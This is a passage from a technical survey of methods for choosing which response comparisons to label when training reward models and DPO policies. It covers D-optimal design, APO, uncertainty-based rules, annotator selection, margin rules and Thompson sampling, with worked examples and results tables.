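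det(H + p(1 − p) zzᵀ) = det(H) · (1 + p(1 − p) · w(z)²)

A D-optimal rule that picks one comparison at a time therefore takes the one with the largest p(1 − p) · w(z)².

Suppose H = diag(2, 1), as after the four labels on (1, 0) in the earlier example. The comparison (0, 1) has a width of 1 and (1, 0) has a width of 0.71, so APO picks (0, 1) whatever the head predicts. The D-optimal rule also depends on the predictions. Suppose the head gives one response in (0, 1) a 95% chance of winning and each response in (1, 0) a 50% chance. The D-optimal score is then about 0.05 for (0, 1) and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for (1, 0), so the rule picks (1, 0). It would pick (0, 1) if the predicted winner in that comparison had less than an 85% chance.

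The rule can favour a clearer comparison over a close one, because a longer difference vector carries more information until the winner becomes too predictable. Along a single direction with a true weight of 1, where the vector's length equals the reward difference, a label on a vector of length 1 adds 0.20 to H. The gain peaks at 0.44 for a length of 2.4, where labellers choose the better response 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 for a length of 6. Shen and colleagues recommend "moderate reward differences", and this calculation suggests roughly how large those are.

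The factor p(1 − p) comes from the fitted head, which may be wrong. If the head predicts 99% for a comparison whose true probability is 50%, the factor is 0.01 instead of 0.25, and the width must be five times larger to give the same score. An overconfident head can therefore make the rule less likely to choose the comparisons whose labels would correct the head. This is not a problem at the start, when θ̂ = 0 and every prediction is 50%.

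Replacing H with the unweighted matrix V removes the factor. Adding a comparison z then multiplies the determinant by 1 + w(z)², so the D-optimal rule picks the comparison with the largest w(z), as APO's practical version does when it updates V after every pick.

### Using the last layer of a small network

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to features that a small neural network learns from the embeddings. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and a linear output. They use the 64 inputs to the output layer as the features and calculate H from them. For Gemma-2B, this shrinks H from 2,048 × 2,048 to 64 × 64, so even a batch of 125 comparisons can cover every direction. After each batch they retrain the whole network, which changes the features.

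They test two versions. D-opt maximises the determinant for the new batch alone, while past-aware D-opt adds the information from earlier labels.

Checking every possible batch of 500 from 20,000 candidates is impossible, so they use an approximation. They start with all the candidates included and calculate how quickly the determinant would fall if each one received less weight. They then keep the candidates with the largest effect, which is proportional to

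p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z

Here M is the information matrix of the whole candidate set, and in the past-aware version it also includes the earlier labels. A comparison scores highly if its winner is uncertain and few other candidates measure the same direction.

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with responses from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each round started with 500 random prompts and 20,000 pairs of their responses. The rules selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs per round, and an existing reward model labelled them. Shen and colleagues compared eight methods over five runs, including these:

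| Baseline | Which comparisons it selects |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy | those with predictions closest to 50% |
| Maximum difference | those with the largest predicted reward difference |
| det(XtX) | those that maximise the determinant without p(1 − p) |
| Coreset | a subset that should give nearly the same fit as all the candidates |
| BatchBALD | the batch with the highest information gain as a whole |

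The test used 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each and measured how well each reward model ranked the responses and how good its top choice was. Both D-optimal versions beat the other methods and varied less between runs. The D-optimal score combines the prediction with the difference vectors, which helps explain this result. Entropy sampling uses only the prediction and det(XtX) uses only the difference vectors, and both did worse.

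Smaller batches improved both D-optimal versions, but Shen and colleagues saw no clear trend for the other methods. Doubling the number of candidate prompts or the number of hidden units made little difference.

All the methods generally learned faster when they could compare responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling gained the most. One likely reason is that two responses to the same prompt often get a prediction near 50% because they are nearly identical, which is less common across prompts. However, a person may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good legal explanation, even though a reward model can score both. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes rewards are comparable across prompts.

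The paper plots its results but does not state how many labels the rules saved. A reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment does not test the rules on the mistakes people make when they label comparisons.

### Designs fixed before labelling

Leaving out p(1 − p) lets a team plan all the labelling in advance, as with APO's V. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, do this with a method called Dope. It gives each comparison i a share πᵢ of the budget and maximises the determinant of

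V_π = Σ πᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ

The goal of G-optimal design is instead to make the largest width in the pool as small as possible. APO's guarantee also depends on this largest width. The same shares achieve both goals, by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to lists of several responses, where labellers either rank the responses or rate each one.

Part of the proof is short. With any shares, the average squared width, weighted by those shares, is

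Σ πᵢ zᵢᵀV_π⁻¹zᵢ = d

The largest squared width is therefore at least d, and by the theorem the best design reaches exactly d. After T labels with this design, no comparison in the pool has an unweighted squared width above d/T. With d = 2,048 and T = 10,000, the largest width is 0.45.

The shares rarely give whole numbers of labels. An optimal design can use up to d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, and rounding up adds at most one label for each. With d = 50, rounding up can add up to 1,275 labels. With d = 2,048, the limit is 2.1 million, which is more than most pools contain, so rounding up could mean labelling the entire pool.

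The design may also put many of the labels on rare comparisons. In the earlier pool of 1,000 ordinary prompts and one odd one, D-optimal design splits the 50 labels equally between the two difference vectors, so the odd prompt gets 25. Mukherjee and colleagues give a similar example in which, with 1,000 questions and three dimensions, the bound on the squared error is 333 times larger for uniform sampling. Such a design limits the error on the worst prompt, but it uses labels poorly if the aim is good average quality. It also needs many labels on the same comparison, which existing datasets rarely have.

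Their objective counts the response pairs that the fitted head ranks in the wrong order, and they report fewer such errors than several baselines on question-answering data.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) use the same design to limit the suboptimality gap. Their method, ODPO, finds the shares with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which starts with equal shares and repeatedly moves some of the budget to the widest comparison. They prove an upper bound on the expected gap and a lower bound for any method, and both scale as d/√T up to logarithmic factors. The constants differ by a factor of about 18,000, and both results assume at least d² labels, or 4.2 million for d = 2,048.

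Scheid and colleagues also show that no rule for choosing from a stream can guarantee that the gap shrinks if an adversary can decide which prompts arrive and when. For example, the last prompt might depend on a direction in which no earlier responses differed.

### What leaving out the predictions costs

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a design without p(1 − p) need not be optimal under the Bradley–Terry model. They ran a simulation with 5-dimensional embeddings, 10,000 candidate comparisons and 1,000 labels from randomly assigned annotators. They then measured the determinant of the covariance matrix of the fitted weights, where smaller is better:

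| Rule | Determinant (in units of 10⁻¹¹) |
| --- | --- |
| D-optimal with p(1 − p) | 41 |
| APO | 282 |
| D-optimal without p(1 − p) | 463 |
| Random sampling | 190,035 |

These numbers make the differences look larger than they are. In five dimensions the determinant shrinks roughly as 1/T⁵, so random sampling would need about 5.4 times as many labels to match the best rule in the table. Leaving out p(1 − p) requires about 60% more labels.

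Even so, the fitted weights were far from the true ones. With the best rule in the table, their average distance from the true weights was 1.48, while the true weight vector has length 1.12. A head with every weight at zero would therefore have been closer, though it could not rank responses.

A design for a neural reward model has to treat the model as approximately linear, as Shen and colleagues do with the last layer. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey for statisticians that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

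### Asking only about unclear winners

Uncertainty sampling is a much older rule that picks the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%. It ignores how uncertain the model is about that probability, so it can keep selecting pairs of responses that really are equally good.

Zhao and Jun choose comparisons using both the predicted reward difference and the width of its interval. They argue that APO and D-optimal design waste labels on comparisons whose winner is already clear. Suppose the predicted difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one comparison and 0.1 ± 0.6 for another. APO picks the first comparison because its interval is wider, even though that interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and one response is almost certainly better. The second comparison's interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7, so either response could be better.

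Their greedy rule picks the comparison with the largest

c · w(z) − |zᵀθ̂|

Here c converts the width into half the length of the confidence interval. The score is how much that half-length must shrink before the interval excludes zero. It is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 for the first comparison and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the second, so the rule picks the second.

With c = 0 the rule is uncertainty sampling, and with a very large c it is APO. For a fixed c, it behaves more like APO early on, when widths are large, and shifts toward uncertainty sampling as labels narrow them.

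Zhao and Jun compare it with APO on a simple pool of d comparisons, each measuring a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is ε. Finding the sign of a weight takes a number of labels proportional to one over its square, so the last comparison needs about 1/ε² labels and each of the others needs about one. APO spreads its labels almost evenly, so every comparison gets as many as the hardest one needs:

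- APO: d/ε²
- Zhao and Jun's rule: d + 1/ε²

With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 labels for APO and 200 for the greedy rule, but they leave out constants and logarithms. With the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of error, the counts rise to about 9.7 million and 173,000, a similar ratio. The proof relies on the confidence intervals described earlier, which do not strictly apply when previous answers influence which comparisons are chosen.

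### An algorithm with a guarantee

Zhao and Jun's other algorithm does have a valid guarantee, because it collects fresh labels at the end. It works in rounds, and after each round it halves its target for the error in the predicted reward differences. In every round it divides its labels so that the largest width among the remaining comparisons is small, and collects enough labels to reach the target. It then removes the comparisons whose predicted reward difference is above the target. Close comparisons stay longest, so the algorithm measures them most precisely.

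The bound on the number of labels the method needs depends on how close the comparisons in the pool actually are, whereas the bounds for APO are worst-case bounds. Zhao and Jun prove that the main term of their bound is within a constant factor of a lower bound that holds for any method. The constant is 1.2 if no true reward difference exceeds 2, and about 124 if the limit is 6.9.

But the algorithm needs a warm-up phase to get a first estimate of θ. With d = 2,048, a pool of 10,000 comparisons and a 5% chance of error, the formula for the length of this phase gives over 100 billion labels. Zhao and Jun's experiment uses a shorter warm-up of 75 labels for 15-dimensional embeddings.

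That experiment used 100 artificial comparisons, 60 easy and 40 hard, and measured how many had a predicted difference larger than its estimated uncertainty. The algorithm did better than all five baselines at about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest. It used most of its labels on the hard comparisons, which differed mainly along one shared direction, and this left wide intervals for many easy comparisons. The measure favours the algorithm because it is close to the target that the algorithm optimises. The budgets allow 100 to 200 labels per comparison, whereas most preference datasets have between one and five.

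### The greedy rule on human preferences

The tests of the greedy rule are more realistic. Zhao and Jun fitted a linear head to Gemma 2 embeddings of Anthropic-HH, selecting 50 comparisons at a time, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different training and test sets. The greedy rule predicted the preferred response more accurately than random sampling, uncertainty sampling, APO, D-optimal design and selective sampling. Selective sampling is a rule for streams that takes the first comparison without a clear winner.

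D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up with the greedy rule. This fits the idea that covering new directions matters most at first and close comparisons matter more later. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design fell behind because it ignores the labels. But their formula for it includes p(1 − p), which depends on the labels, so their explanation holds only if they ran the unweighted version.

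Zhao and Jun also tested whether better accuracy leads to better responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, the fitted head picked one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. The results favoured the greedy rule over every baseline, at three label budgets and with both judges. The lead over D-optimal design was relatively small, and some confidence intervals included zero. They did not train a policy and leave open how much the better reward model would improve one.

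### How much near ties matter

The greedy rule favours the hardest comparisons, which may be the least useful for a policy. With a true difference of 0.1, labellers choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. Identifying the better response at two standard errors then takes about 1,600 labels, and choosing the wrong one loses only 0.1 in reward. With a difference of 1, it takes about 15 labels, and the wrong choice loses ten times as much reward. In the example with d = 100, the greedy rule uses about half its labels on the one comparison that matters least.

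Scheid and colleagues make a related argument for minimising lost reward instead of identifying the best response. Two responses can have arbitrarily close rewards, so it may not matter which is best.

Zhao and Jun object that the suboptimality gap depends only on the response the policy picks. A reward model can have a gap of zero and still put the second-best and third-best responses in the wrong order, which matters when training uses the whole ranking. This is a good reason to measure more than the top choice, but not to count every mistake equally, because swapping two responses with nearly equal rewards has little effect on training wherever they are in the ranking.

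A stronger reason to label near ties is that their labels also help with other comparisons. Labels are noisiest when the win probability p is 50%, but p is also most sensitive to the reward difference there. The second effect is larger, so the information a label gives about the reward difference, p(1 − p), peaks at 50%. If few labels cover the direction of a near tie's vector, labelling it can improve predictions across the pool. Once that direction is well covered, more labels on the near tie do little except settle which response wins.

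Exact ties are a bigger problem. Zhao and Jun assume that one response in every comparison is better, but real pools such as *HelpSteer3-Preference* contain ties. The interval for a tie will usually keep including zero, so the rule eventually uses most of its labels on ties. A simple remedy is to stop asking about a comparison once its whole interval lies within a small range around zero, such as −0.2 to 0.2.

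### Avoiding near-copies in a batch

Labelling vendors need batches, and the best single comparisons do not always make the best batch. Suppose a team wants two comparisons from this pool, with λ = 1 and the unweighted matrix V:

| Comparison | Width at the start | Width after picking A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| B = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| C = (0, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

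Picking the two widest comparisons at once selects A and B, which measure almost the same thing, and gives V a determinant of 2.83. Updating V after the first pick selects A and C instead, and gives a determinant of 3.28.

This update does not need A's label, so a team can build the whole batch before sending it out. The same method works for D-optimal selection with p(1 − p) if the team keeps the predictions fixed until the labels arrive. Picking comparisons one at a time can miss the best batch, but it achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in log det(V).

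With a linear head, updating every width after each pick also takes little computation, just one dot product per comparison. With 2,048 dimensions and a pool of 10,000 comparisons, that is about 25 million multiplications per pick, so choosing a batch of 1,000 takes seconds. There is little reason to take the top of a fixed ranking instead.

The approximation that Shen and colleagues use avoids near-copies differently, by comparing each candidate with the whole pool, where A and B already cover the first direction. Without p(1 − p), it scores A at 0.36, B at 0.29 and C at 0.39, so it also selects A and C. But two identical comparisons get the same score, so a batch can still contain both.

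Uncertainty sampling has no width to update while a batch is being chosen, so if the head predicts 50% for 20 nearly identical comparisons, they all stay at the top of the ranking until the labels arrive. The greedy rule by Zhao and Jun can update its first term within a batch, which lowers the scores of comparisons that nearly match those already chosen.

Liu and colleagues tested different batch sizes in their simulation, filling each batch from the top of the ranking. For D-optimal design without p(1 − p), the determinant rose from 463 with single picks to 1,859 with batches of 50, equivalent to losing about a quarter of the labels. With p(1 − p), it fell from 41 to 21. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the determinant for random sampling varied between about 105,000 and 295,000 even though batch size cannot affect it.

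### Choosing who answers

The same question can be more informative when one person answers it than when another does. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a rationality β for each topic, and assume that the first response wins with probability

σ(β · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

An annotator with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a large β nearly always picks the better response. Dual active learning chooses the comparison and the annotator together to maximise the determinant.

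For a reward difference of u, a label adds β² · σ̇(βu) · zzᵀ to the information matrix. Doubling β therefore has the same effect as doubling the length of z. This helps with close comparisons but can hurt with clear ones:

| True reward difference | Information from β = 1 | Information from β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

The more reliable annotator is over three times as informative about the close comparison, but less informative about the clear one. An annotator who always picks the better response shows which one is better, but not by how much, whereas occasional mistakes reveal the size of the difference. For any comparison, the most informative annotator is right about 92% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative.

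They conclude that a project should not rely only on lawyers to compare answers to legal questions. The theorem only weakly supports this advice, because it assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences and that non-experts just make more random mistakes. Non-experts may instead consistently prefer confident wrong answers, which would bias the reward model. The advantage of the less reliable annotator also disappears if the aim is only to find out which response is better.

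The method needs values of β before it can choose annotators. In an experiment on PRISM, Liu and colleagues divided the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then estimated β and the reward weights together from preference data. To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. Setting it for one group would have been enough, so their choice also assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic. A new project would have to use some of its labels for these estimates before selection could start.

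They then selected 5,000 labels using embeddings from Gemma-7B and repeated the experiment 20 times. To test the reward models, they had each one choose among the two to four responses to each question and averaged the scores people had given to its choices:

| What the rule chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
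| Comparisons only, D-optimal without p(1 − p) | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Neither (random sampling) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Comparisons only, D-optimal with p(1 − p) | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Choosing both gave the best results, and Liu and colleagues report that it beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. But with batches of 100, it beat random sampling by only 0.5 points, which is less than the 0.6-point difference between random sampling's scores in the two columns.

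When comparisons were chosen individually, D-optimal selection with p(1 − p) did worse than random sampling at both batch sizes, and APO did worse still. D-optimal selection had a large advantage in the simulation, but there the reward was linear in the embedding, which may not be true of people's preferences in PRISM. Taking the top-ranked comparisons in 3,072 dimensions may also have filled the batches with nearly identical ones.

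The gains were larger on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. On its easy AlpacaEval comparisons, with batches of 50, choosing both gave 91% accuracy, compared with 79% for random sampling and 76% for APO. On coding problems in six programming languages, choosing both gave 56–63% accuracy, compared with 53–58% for random sampling.

Each PRISM comparison records only one person's preference. If the rule assigns the comparison to a different group, someone has to simulate that group's answer, and a simulation based on the estimated β would favour a method that relies on the same estimates. A live test would need several people available for each comparison.

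### Which rule suits which aim

| Aim | Rule | Needs labels between picks or batches? | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate weights in every direction | D-optimal design with p(1 − p) | Yes | An overconfident head hides useful comparisons |
| A labelling plan fixed in advance | D-optimal design without p(1 − p), such as Dope or ODPO | No | Many labels go to rare or obvious comparisons |
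| A small error on the worst prompt | G-optimal design or APO | Not with V | Average quality may not improve |
| The right winner in every comparison | Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | Yes | Ties use up the budget |
| Refining a head that already covers the pool | Uncertainty sampling | Yes | It neglects other directions and repeats near-copies |
| The best use of annotators with different skills | Dual active learning | Yes | Wrong estimates of reliability, or biased annotators |
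| A fit that represents the pool even if the reward is not linear | Random sampling | No | It misses rare kinds of prompt |

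## Choosing comparisons while the language model is being trained

Labels on old responses give little information about the policy's current mistakes, so many projects sample new candidate responses from the policy after each round of training. The pool of candidates then changes with every update, and so do the embeddings if they come from the policy.

### Keeping the information matrix up to date

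An information matrix is valid only for the embeddings used to compute it. For example, with λ = 1 and the unweighted matrix V, four labels on z = (1, 0) give a width of 0.45 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1). If a policy update then swaps the two coordinates, the same four comparisons have z = (0, 1). The old matrix gives a new comparison of this kind a width of 1, so APO would select it for labeling even though four like it are already labeled. Real updates change embeddings less, but they cause the same kind of error.

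One solution is to keep a separate frozen encoder for selection, as described earlier. The policy may then learn differences that the encoder barely registers. For example, if the policy starts to put the answer before the explanation and the frozen embedding hardly records the order, z is close to zero for pairs that differ mainly in order, and no width-based rule will select them for people to compare.

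Another option is to take embeddings from the current policy and recompute the old ones at intervals. For 10,000 labels in 20 batches of 500, recomputing before every batch takes 190,000 forward passes in total. If each batch is chosen from a pool ten times its size, the policy also has to generate 200,000 new responses. This takes much more compute because the policy generates text one token at a time, so recomputing the embeddings adds only modestly to the total.

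The remaining option is to replace the embeddings with other quantities from the policy, such as its log-probabilities or gradients. Most of the methods that train with DPO do this.

Training also makes the policy's responses more alike. If the policy gives the same answer to a question 90% of the time and a particular alternative the rest of the time, two random responses contain both answers only 18% of the time. Sixteen responses contain both answers 81% of the time, so a rule that picks two of the sixteen can usually pick two with different answers. Selecting responses within a prompt may therefore become more useful as training proceeds.

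### Who sees the responses

Exploring means showing people responses that may be bad. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that whether this matters depends on who the people are. No one is worse off when a paid annotator compares two poor answers, but a chatbot user who sees them has a poor experience, even if the resulting label is informative.

For users, the quantity to minimise is the regret, added up over all rounds:

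regret in one round = r(x, y*) − [r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂)] / 2

Here y* is the best response. If it has reward 3, showing responses with rewards 3 and 1 gives a regret of 1, and showing two responses with reward −1 gives a regret of 4. When responses are shown to annotators, only the quality of the final policy matters, and APO and D-optimal design assume this aim. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes design a selection rule for one setting and evaluate it in the other.

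### The reward inside DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, but it still contains a reward model. The derivation, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives, starts from the usual objective E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The policy that maximises it, and the same equation solved for the reward, are

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

r(x, y) = τ log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ log Z(x)

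Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. DPO therefore defines the implicit reward

r̂(x, y) = τ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and minimises the Bradley–Terry log-loss with r̂ as the reward. With τ = 0.2, suppose training has made one response 148 times more likely than it was under the starting model and left another unchanged. The difference in implicit reward is 0.2 × log 148 = 1, so the model predicts that labellers prefer the first response 73% of the time.

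The implicit reward gives a prediction for any comparison but no measure of uncertainty, so each method has to add one. Mehta and colleagues use dropout, as described earlier. Before training starts, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every prediction is 50%.

Experiments with fresh responses also lack existing labels, so researchers nearly always use another model as the labeller.

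### Large margins: Active Preference Learning

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, select comparisons that the policy is most confident about. Their method, APL, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random set of prompts and estimate the entropy of the policy's responses to each, from eight samples per prompt.
2. Keep the prompts with the highest entropy and generate two responses to each.
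3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest margin |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)| to the labeller.
4. Reset the policy to its starting weights and train it with DPO on all the labels so far.

The margin rule is the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Muldrew and colleagues justify it with the DPO gradient, which weights each comparison by the probability the model gave to the losing response being preferred. If the model is 95% sure of the wrong response, the weight is 0.95, so the label produces a large correction.

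However, if the model is right, the factor is only 0.05. If it is right a fraction q of the time, the average factor is 0.95 − 0.9q. A comparison with a 50% prediction always has a factor of 0.5, so the confident comparisons have a higher average only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. An analysis of the selected data did find many confident mistakes. The rule may also succeed because responses in pairs with a large margin really differ, as do those in pairs with a long difference vector in D-optimal design.

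The experiments used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on IMDb reviews and Pythia with 805 million on TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. (GPT-3.5 would have been cheaper, but when asked twice about the same 50 pairs, it gave the same answer only about 60% of the time, against over 90% for GPT-4.) The table shows average win rates over nine runs, against the starting model for IMDb and against human summaries for TL;DR:

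| Task | Labels | Random sampling | Margin only | Entropy, then margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| IMDb | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| IMDb | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Muldrew and colleagues report an average gain of 1–6 percentage points. On IMDb, the full method with 512 labels slightly beat random sampling with 768, a saving of about a third. The rules did not clearly differ with the first 128 labels, as expected when every margin is zero.

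Entropy alone did about as well as random sampling, and estimating it takes a lot of computation. On TL;DR, the full method generated about 65,000 responses for this estimate before choosing 128 comparisons. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend using the margin by itself.

Both measures may depend on length, since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A long response has more terms in which the policy can differ from the starting model, so choosing comparisons with large margins may partly favor long responses.

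Results for "APL" in other papers need some care to interpret. *CoAct* (2026) uses it as a baseline but describes it as picking the pairs with the smallest margin, which is the reverse of the original rule. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests an APL-style rule with newer models and finds that random selection is hard to beat.

### Skipping the label when the model is confident

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) treat prompts as a stream and decide for each one whether to ask for a label. APPO, their version with a guarantee, and ADPO, their practical version, measure uncertainty differently.

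APPO assumes a linear reward on known, fixed features. For each prompt, it draws one response at random. It estimates how much better each other response is than the first, adds c times the confidence width, and picks the one with the highest total as the second response. If the width for this pair is at most a threshold Γ, APPO shows the pair without asking for a label. Otherwise, it replaces the first response with one drawn from the policy, asks for a label, and updates the policy.

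The guarantee depends on Δ, the smallest non-zero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response to it. The main steps of the proof, without constants and logarithms, are short:

- When the width is at most Γ, the estimate is too high by at most 2cΓ. APPO sets Γ so that this is below Δ. The chosen response then loses less than Δ, and only the best response does, so these rounds have no regret.
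- Every label goes to a pair with a width above Γ. The squared widths add up to about d, as in the proof for APO, so there are at most about d/Γ² labels. Since c is about √d, Γ is about Δ/√d, and the number of labels is Õ(d²/Δ²).
- The regret in the labelled rounds is at most about c times the sum of their widths. This gives √d · √(d · d²/Δ²) = d²/Δ.

The total regret is therefore Õ(d²/Δ), regardless of how many prompts arrive. Ji and colleagues count only the loss from the first response, arguing that users will take the better one.

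With d = 2,048 and Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is about 420 million labels. Δ is a minimum over all prompts, so one near tie between the two best answers to a single prompt makes the bound much larger. The algorithm needs to know Δ in advance, and Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, which would use more labels.

ADPO replaces the width with the DPO margin. It collects a label when the margin is below 1.5, meaning the predicted winner has less than an 82% chance of being preferred. Otherwise it trains on the policy's own prediction as if it were a label. (The formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but the text and the label counts fit this version.) Labellers therefore see every true tie but never see an unfamiliar comparison if the policy's prediction is confident. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover ADPO.

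They tested it by fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons with existing labels, so the policy did not write the responses. The scores are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
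| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO matches DPO with about half the labels, but so does DPO when training stops early. Selecting comparisons without also training on the policy's predictions did slightly worse than ordinary DPO with fewer labels. The gain therefore came from training on those predictions rather than from choosing which comparisons to label.

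The gain is also uneven. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but averaged 0.3 points lower across the other five benchmarks. None of the six benchmarks measures whether people prefer the model's answers.

### Widths from the policy's own features

DPO can also have a confidence width like that of a linear reward model. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the policy as linear in its last layer. Their assumption about the policy's log-probabilities is the one with which Das and colleagues extend APO to DPO. The predicted probability that labellers prefer the first response is then

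p = σ(τ(zᵀθ − b)), where b = log[π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

Each label adds τ² p(1 − p) zzᵀ to the information matrix, and D-optimal design chooses comparisons as before. At the start, p is 50% for every comparison, so the choice depends only on z. This is an advantage over the margin rule, which cannot rank the comparisons at that point.

Kveton and colleagues study both buying labels for a fixed pool and training on a subset of existing labels to save computation. Their algorithms, ADPO and ADPO+, are unrelated to the ADPO of Ji and colleagues. Kveton and colleagues prove that for both algorithms, the error in the predicted log-odds shrinks as d/√n with n labels, up to logarithmic factors. The proof allows only one label per prompt, which is realistic, but it requires a diverse pool. They report that the methods also perform well on language models, where the assumption holds only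 approximately.

Even training only the last layer of a language model would not satisfy it exactly. The model normalises its probabilities at every token, and the normalising constants depend on the preceding tokens, so they do not cancel when two responses differ.

Lin and colleagues' ActiveDPO (ICLR 2026) avoids the restriction to the last layer by using the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the policy's weights. The gradient measures how a small change to each weight would change the reward, so two responses with similar gradients would affect the policy similarly in training. The difference between the two gradients replaces z, and the rule picks the widest comparison under V.

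The full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so ActiveDPO computes gradients only for small added LoRA matrices and projects them to 8,192 dimensions. Fewer dimensions gave worse results, and more gave no improvement. The method updates V after each pick within a batch. After each round of training, it recomputes the gradients of all the comparisons labelled so far to keep V valid as the policy changes.

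In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the selection rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final policies. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on TL;DR and on long answers to questions. They report that ActiveDPO achieved higher average rewards than random sampling, APO and APL, although in one setting its lead had disappeared by the last round.

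After a good first round on Llama-2, APL did worse than random sampling. Lin and colleagues suggest that large margins reveal mistakes only while the implicit reward is still poor, and that later most confident predictions are right, so the labels just confirm them. This explanation agrees with the calculation above, in which the margin rule works only if the policy is wrong about most of its confident predictions.

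To show that the best data depend on the model, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples and then trained both versions on three sets of comparisons. One set of comparisons produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A frozen encoder with V would select the same comparisons from the same pool for both versions, so it could not adapt to what each version lacks.

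This is a reasonable argument for using the policy's features, but the comparison with APO does not isolate their effect. ActiveDPO chose from fresh responses while APO kept the original ones, so ActiveDPO's lead could come from the gradients, the fresh responses or both. Running APO on frozen embeddings of the fresh responses would separate the two effects.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward model at random and acts as if it were correct. While the plausible models rank different responses highest, different draws lead to different choices, so the method explores. Once they all rank the same response highest, it keeps choosing that response, so exploration stops without anyone having to decide when.

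Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used it with frozen embeddings from Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Their reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. A penalty pulled each network towards its own random starting weights, so that they continued to disagree where there were few labels. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, from which one of four rules chose two:

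| Rule | How it chooses the pair |
| --- | --- |
| Passive | draws both at random |
| Boltzmann | favours responses with high predicted rewards, without using uncertainty |
| Infomax | takes the pair whose win probability varies most across the ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | takes the favourite response of one random network and the favourite of another |

Infomax is a finer version of the disagreement rule of Christiano and colleagues, with probabilities in place of predicted winners. An ensemble of two networks shows how it differs from double Thompson sampling:

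| Response | Reward from network 1 | Reward from network 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

One network predicts a 95% chance that C beats D, and the other predicts 5%. For A beating B, their predictions are 73% and 27%. Infomax selects C and D for comparison because the networks disagree more about that pair, even though both networks give C and D low scores. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because one network scores A highest and the other scores B highest.

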